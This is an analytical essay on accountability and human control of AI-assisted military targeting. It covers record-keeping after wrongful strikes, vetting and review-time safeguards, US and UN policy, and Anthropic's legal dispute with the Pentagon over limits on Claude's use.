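A commander can be blamed for using a poorly understood system only if somebody had the job of explaining it. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) give that job to integrators, who fit an AI system into an organisation's existing software and procedures. Integrators tell developers how people will use the system and teach users what its output means. Müller and colleagues think integrators go unnoticed when they do their job well. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error", although the fault may lie in how developers and users were connected.

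In the drilling-rig case, the table of participants left out whoever designed the approving officer's screen, which hid the score and the skipped check. This person may have influenced the officer's decision more than anyone else, although they did not train the model or approve the strike.

One of the paper's examples is from 1942, when Japanese forces kept using the same codeword, "AF", for one location. To find out what it meant, the Americans sent a false message that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame the way people used the codes more than the mathematics behind them, and think better training would have helped.

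The paper describes integrators' work from the first discussion of what a system is for, through data collection, testing and training, to maintenance and plans for shutting it down. Integrators often lack the power these duties require. A senior user can overrule them or end a consultant's contract, so integrators have a reason to keep quiet about problems. The paper recommends mandatory training, minimum standards for the role and regular discussions with users.

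The paper is about decisions to go to war, which offer few past cases to learn from and no way to find out what would have happened otherwise. Integrators of targeting software should find their work easier, because there are many strikes and someone can often establish what each one hit. But the paper argues from historical examples and doesn't test whether better integration reduces mistakes. The best support for its argument from targeting is the reported misunderstanding at Central Command over whether Maven would flag old records. An integrator should have asked the staff and Palantir about this before the war. Müller and colleagues think the integrator's role in the US military falls mainly to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which took over all oversight of the Maven Smart System only after the war had begun.

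### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Without records, investigators cannot tell these contributions apart. Airwars reports that after a US strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq in February 2024, his brother Anmar had to identify the remains, which the family took two days to gather. Almost a year later, they received a condolence letter signed by the US Air Force chief of staff. It contained no explanation of how the strike had happened or whether anyone would be held responsible. Anmar says the United States paid the family nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered them about £141 towards repairing their house.

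Central Command said both that it had found no indication that AI was used and that it could not tell whether it was. Both answers may be true, because the "comprehensive internal investigation" its spokesperson cited may have had no records of AI use to examine. If so, the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that AI was not used.

The United States is responsible for the strike with or without AI, since its forces carried it out. But the strike could have gone wrong in very different ways. A model may have mislabelled the parked car and an analyst accepted the label. The car may have been a lawful target, and al-Rawi may have walked up to it too late for anyone to react. Or the staff may have relied on a bad informant and used no AI. The table lists some records that would distinguish these possibilities.

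| Question | Record needed | Whose conduct it would clarify |
|---|---|---|
| Did a model flag the car? | The model's version and output, kept with the target file | Developers, and those who approved the model |
| What did the approving officer see? | A copy of the screen, with scores and warnings | The officer, the analyst and the integrator |
| What else did the staff check? | The sources they consulted, with times | The staff, and the commander who set the pace |
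| Was the system within its approved limits? | The legal review and its conditions | The commander and the lawyers |
| Could anyone see al-Rawi in time? | Video from the aircraft | The crew and the officer directing the strike |

Filler points out that software can record what people considered and rejected in more detail than human memory allows. AI could therefore make responsibility easier to trace than it was when staffs worked by telephone and paper. Filler also distinguishes traceability from accountability. A log can record that an officer ignored a warning, but someone still has to read the log and act on it.

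### Gaps in law, in proof and in will

The remaining gaps need different remedies. Better records would close a gap in proof, and officials could close a gap in will under the existing rules. A gap in law would remain even with complete records and willing officials.

The clearest gap in law concerns people who were careless but not criminal. Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, though gross failures can be evidence of the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. Crootof thinks only people who act wilfully should be war criminals, but calls the result a loophole for accidents. Victims have no guaranteed way to get compensation, and their families generally cannot claim it from US military contractors that supply defective software, because those contractors are protected from product liability. US law also has a gap in the review of decision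 support, since US policy covers only weapons and weapon systems.

States have less room than individuals to escape responsibility. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that the actions of a state's armed forces count as the state's own, whether a person or a program carried them out. A state that skips a feasible check has therefore broken the law even if nobody meant to harm civilians. This is hard to enforce because an international court normally needs a state's consent to hear a case against it.

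The al-Rawi case involves a gap in proof, at least about the role of AI. Other cases may only appear to have such a gap because outsiders can't see the evidence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* observes that a state could hold all the evidence needed to establish responsibility and disclose none of it to its own public. Publication then depends on the state's willingness, as it did in July 2026 when US lawmakers demanded the findings on Minab (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

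Much of the problem in the United States is a lack of will. After a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon set up offices and hired about 166 people for the work. Crootof reports that under Hegseth it dropped the policies, eliminated the posts and closed the offices. The Pentagon could restore them, and record which strikes use AI, without waiting for a new treaty. It could also pay al-Rawi's family without admitting that it had broken the law.

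## Ways of keeping these systems under control

Changes within the armed forces are the quickest way to make strikes safer, because people there maintain the databases, set the pace of strikes and install updates. Laws, treaties and suppliers' contracts can require safeguards or forbid some uses, but military personnel still have to put those rules into practice.

No armed force seems to have published a trial comparing targeting staffs with and without a given safeguard. The evidence for safeguards comes from known failures, experiments on human judgment and practice in civilian fields. The table matches the main failures to measures that an armed force could adopt by itself.

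| Failure | Measure | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old record passes for a current one | Compulsory vetting with fresh sources | The school in Minab | There may be too few vetters |
| Staff ignore warnings | A block that only a named officer can lift | The bypassed warnings before Minab | The officer may lift it every time |
| Several checks repeat one mistake | A check against a source of different origin | The arithmetic of independent errors | Some sites have no second source |
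| Reviewers accept everything | A minimum review time and planted false targets | Experiments on automation bias | Extra time adds no information |
| An update brings new errors | Running old and new versions side by side, then retesting | Civilian research on reliability | Both versions may share an error |
| Nobody learns that a strike was wrong | Logs and random audits | El Buur and the al-Rawi case | Investigators cannot reach every site |
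| Nobody will halt a popular system | A stopping rule set in advance | The Dutch data centre, which stopped only under outside pressure | A commander may overrule it |

### Vetting and the age of the evidence

Vetting is optional in US doctrine, and the Minab strike is a strong argument for making it compulsory for every fixed target. Vetters would have to check each target against sources other than the database it came from.

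Staff need to know how old the evidence in each record is to decide which records most need vetting, but a record may carry several dates. Somebody may have copied it into a new system last month, reviewed it last year and last compared it with a photograph seven years ago. The Minab entry passed several reviews after 2019, so a "last reviewed" date would have made it look fairly current. The useful date is when outside evidence last showed that the building was still military.

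If one military building in 200 passes into civilian use each year, about 34 of the 1,000 targets on a list will have changed after seven years without a check against new evidence. If staff checked every target once a year, about five at most would be out of date at any time. The real rate is unknown, and it is probably lower for missile silos than for buildings on the edge of a base, but the number of wrong entries grows each year the list goes unchecked.

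A warning on old records helps less if most records carry one, because users get used to clicking past it. A firmer rule would stop staff from assigning an aim point to any record past a set age until someone had vetted it. Only a named senior officer could lift the block, and only with a written reason. That officer might still lift it hundreds of times on the first day of a war, but it would be clear who had accepted the risk. An officer who expects to sign for each exception also has good reason to ask for more vetters beforehand.

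### What a limit on pace would cost

A force can limit its pace by setting a minimum review time and approving only as many targets as its qualified reviewers can handle. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Reviewing that many for 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours, or one day's work for 42 people on eight-hour shifts. That is a small addition to the crews and ships involved, if the force has trained the reviewers. Jack Shanahan's remark about how hard it was to fill targeting posts suggests that it may not have.

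A minimum review time would mainly delay strikes on targets that appear during the fighting, because staff can review most fixed targets before a war starts, especially if their own government chooses the date. For targets that appear later, the delay can do serious harm. A launcher may fire and drive off within 20 minutes, and a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. A sensible minimum would therefore be long for a building, shorter for a launcher in open country, and zero for an incoming missile.

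### Updates, earlier versions and the power to stop

Before a new detector replaces the old one, engineers can run both on the same live images without showing the new one's results to the targeting staff. If the two versions examine 2,000 objects a day and disagree about 3% of them, analysts have 60 changed results a day to check by hand. This comparison won't reveal errors that both versions make, so the force also needs a test set of known objects that includes cranes and drilling rigs.

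Some language models already come in fixed versions, which makes them easier to control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how this works with Claude. A deployed model does not change by itself, and is updated only by replacing it with a newly trained one. Before each replacement, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's answers. The Pentagon can therefore know which model it is using, but the data feeds, instructions and tools around the model may still change between tests.

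If a new version performs badly, the force has to be able to go back to the old one. Reinstalling the old version is easier than removing the new one's errors from other records. If the new version mislabelled cranes as launchers for a week, those labels will be in target files, damage assessments and perhaps the training data for its successor. Staff can find and withdraw them all only if each label carries the number of the version that produced it. In Ukraine, going back may not be possible, because the older version may no longer cope with Russia's latest jammers and decoys.

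Someone whose career does not depend on a system must also have the authority to halt it, under a rule set in advance. Besides a limit on wrong labels, the rule could require a suspension after two confirmed wrong strikes with the same cause. The suspension can be partial. For example, if the detector confuses cranes with launchers, the force can stop using it in towns but continue using it in open desert. Staff also need regular practice working without the software, or commanders will feel unable to switch it off.

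### Looking for wrong strikes

Logs help investigators trace mistakes they already know about. To find unknown mistakes, a force could pick strikes at random and investigate each one as thoroughly as if someone had complained. Suppose it picks 300 of 13,000 strikes and finds that nine hit the wrong target. The true rate is then probably between 1.4% and 5.6%, or about 180 to 730 wrong strikes. This range is wide but much more informative than the single active investigation Admiral Cooper reported to the Senate. In enemy territory, investigators would have to rely on satellite images, local reports and phone calls. They would miss some errors, so the true figure could be higher.

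Audits are more credible when the auditors are independent of the targeting command, and the United States has been cutting such staff. Besides closing its civilian-protection offices, the Pentagon has reduced the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons tests in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He called some of its work redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. Congress created the office in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of weapons they wanted to buy.

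The test office looks for errors before a system goes into use, and civilian-protection staff look for the harm it does afterwards. Both have been reduced, so more of the checking falls to the people who build and use the system, who have the least reason to look for its mistakes.

### Control from design to use

Supporters of life-cycle control want to connect these measures, because a mistake that one group notices often has to be corrected by another. At the UN meeting in June, Bode (2026) proposed that armed forces give users ways to send feedback to the people who design and test a system, to contest its output, and to compare that output with other data and intelligence. In Bode's view, such comparisons would help users notice when a system is not working as planned, and would keep their skills from fading.

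In the crane example, an analyst would check the label against a street photograph, reject it and send the case to the engineers. The engineers would reply with what they had changed, and the next shift would see both the complaint and the answer. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab shows why such a channel needs a named person who must answer within a set time. A force could measure how well the channel works by counting the contested labels answered within a week.

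The proposal grew out of AutoPractices, a project funded by the European Research Council, in which Bode's team and a varied group of practitioners and others wrote a set of best practices. It draws on experience but includes no measurement of its effect on mistakes. Bode acknowledges that feedback depends on an organisation being open to it. A commander who punishes analysts for slowing the queue will get few reports through any channel.

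### "Meaningful human command"

Some military researchers think the demand for human control would require too much supervision. *Meaningful Human Command*, by researchers in Australia, argues that "meaningful human control" presumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. The paper's alternative is based on mission command, a method that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. A commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, assigns roles, and follows progress. Subordinates decide how to carry out the task and do not need approval for every step.

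A commander might order a long-range drone to attack armoured vehicles on one stretch of road between two and four in the afternoon, to attack nothing within 500 metres of a village, and to turn back if the camera's view becomes too poor. Giving such an order is more realistic than promising constant supervision of a drone that has lost its radio link. It also makes the commander decide on the limits while there is still time to think.

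Mission command relies on trust, and the Australian doctrine behind the paper bases trust on competence at the task. A commander learns over months what a lieutenant can do, but a software update can change a machine overnight so that it looks the same and makes different mistakes. The researchers accept part of this difficulty, answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

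The approach is also better suited to weapons than to decision support. Boundaries can stop a drone from flying too far, but they do little to help a commander whose software mislabels a crane as a launcher. The commander has not delegated the attack to a machine but may still order a strike on the crane. The ability to contest the label is more useful here than an order with stricter limits.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

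The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before forces receive them. The directive also calls for realistic testing, and for retesting when a system changes, including through machine learning.

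These requirements are useful, but they apply to weapons. The directive's definition, as quoted in *Meaningful Human Command*, covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Maven recommends and a person decides, so it falls outside that definition. The directive does mention software that identifies targets and brings them to an operator's attention, but only as part of a weapon system. Its testing rules may therefore cover a detector built into a missile launcher but not the same detector in a separate targeting program. The directive also sets no minimum time or amount of evidence for the person who approves a target.

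Even among autonomous weapons, some human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases do not need the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases. Tan wants the Pentagon to update its definitions without starting again. A broader change would base duties on how software affects a strike, so that a program that ranks people or buildings for attack would need testing whether or not it is part of a weapon.

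Congress could write such duties into law. Members heard on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A statute would have an advantage over another directive because the board that Hegseth set up to remove obstacles can waive only non-statutory requirements. Congress could require vetting for fixed targets, a record of which strikes used AI, and a minimum staff for the test office. It would also have to ensure that the Pentagon complied, which is difficult while the findings on Minab remain secret.

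### The UN decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Supporters of new rules hoped that its review conference in November 2026 would start negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument". The treaty's member states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

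The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank over the last two days. A clear majority had backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the final morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions.

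Russia holds that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must also consider states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the existing rules were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one.

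The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", and the Red Cross regretted that it contained no clear mandate for binding rules. Both reactions are understandable. The experts now have to produce a text by a deadline, rather than just hold another round of discussion. But the states that weakened the mandate can also block whatever the experts write.

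Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, and most countries joined the resulting ban, though the United States and Russia did not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, five countries that border Russia left the ban because they wanted mines for their defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could still make some weapons harder to sell and use, but its members may abandon it once they feel threatened.

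Even a binding protocol might miss much of the problem. UN guidance cited by Jurist defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, so Maven, Lavender and the Gospel fall outside the talks as long as a person approves each target. The experts have also changed their wording from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase sensibly allows different rules for a ship's defences and for a strike on a house, but it leaves open who decides what the context requires.

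### Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude

Suppliers can try to limit how customers use their products by contract. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

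Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the military had used Claude in that operation.

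A commander has good reason not to want a mission to depend on a phone call to a company. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a technology that a mission depends on. Hegseth added a democratic argument, writing that "unelected tech executives" should not determine what the armed forces do. Anthropic replied that the armed forces make military decisions, but that the company knows how its own models fail.

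Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were a weak form of control. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, enforce its terms by technical means or shut down a model the Pentagon had installed. The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic did not receive the scores. The terms also allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so an officer who approved the wrong building as a target after reading Claude's summary would probably not have breached them.

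Two courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's response, under different laws. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence of such a risk. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

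On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) explains that it rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition. The majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

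The judges also disagreed about how much power a supplier has over its model. Lin said that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". Both points are correct, because an installed model stays the same, but a force that wants the newest model every few months depends on choices its maker has not yet made. A supplier therefore influences a strike less through a clause about permitted uses than through how it trains and tests the next model and what it tells the buyer about that model's errors.

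The second designation stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

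So far the dispute suggests that a supplier can refuse a use but cannot stop a government from buying a similar model from another company. The refusal still has some value as a warning, because it comes from people who know the model well. But according to Bot Mutiny, Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. A supplier facing that choice may not voice its doubts. The Pentagon could avoid this by requiring every supplier to share its test results, including the bad ones, and by promising not to penalize the company for them.

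### Does restraint lose wars?

A serious objection to many of these measures is that they take time or rule out some options, while an enemy may accept no such limits. In January Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". If Ukraine had waited a year for better tests of onboard guidance, it would have lost more drones to jamming, and more of its soldiers would have had to do the drones' work. Civilians also die when an army fails to find the launcher that is firing at their town.

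The usual reply is that unreliable systems lose wars too. In the earlier example of a detector that was right about 8% of the time, an army that struck everything the detector flagged would waste more than 90% of its munitions. Unreliable systems can also kill the army's own troops, which is why the Ukrainian firm DevDroid keeps automatic firing switched off on its machine guns. Soldiers who have seen a system make such mistakes may refuse to use it even after engineers have fixed it.

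With many control measures, a force mostly doesn't have to choose between restraint and victory. Vetting buildings before a war, running two versions of a system side by side and keeping a log all help the force hit its intended targets, and they cost little compared with the weapons.

An army can gain from a system that is often wrong if its weapons are cheap and the people it hits by mistake are not its own. Suppose a strike costs $1,000 and destroying a launcher is worth $1 million. On military value alone, striking would be worthwhile even if only one attack in 500 hit a launcher, and the other 499 might hit farmers' trucks. An army's interest in winning will not prevent those strikes. That takes rules that give weight to the people in the trucks, and such rules will sometimes put an army at a disadvantage. A state under attack may find the disadvantage of a ban on software that chooses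 human targets too great, but it has much less excuse for failing to check whether a building that has been on its target list for years is now a school.
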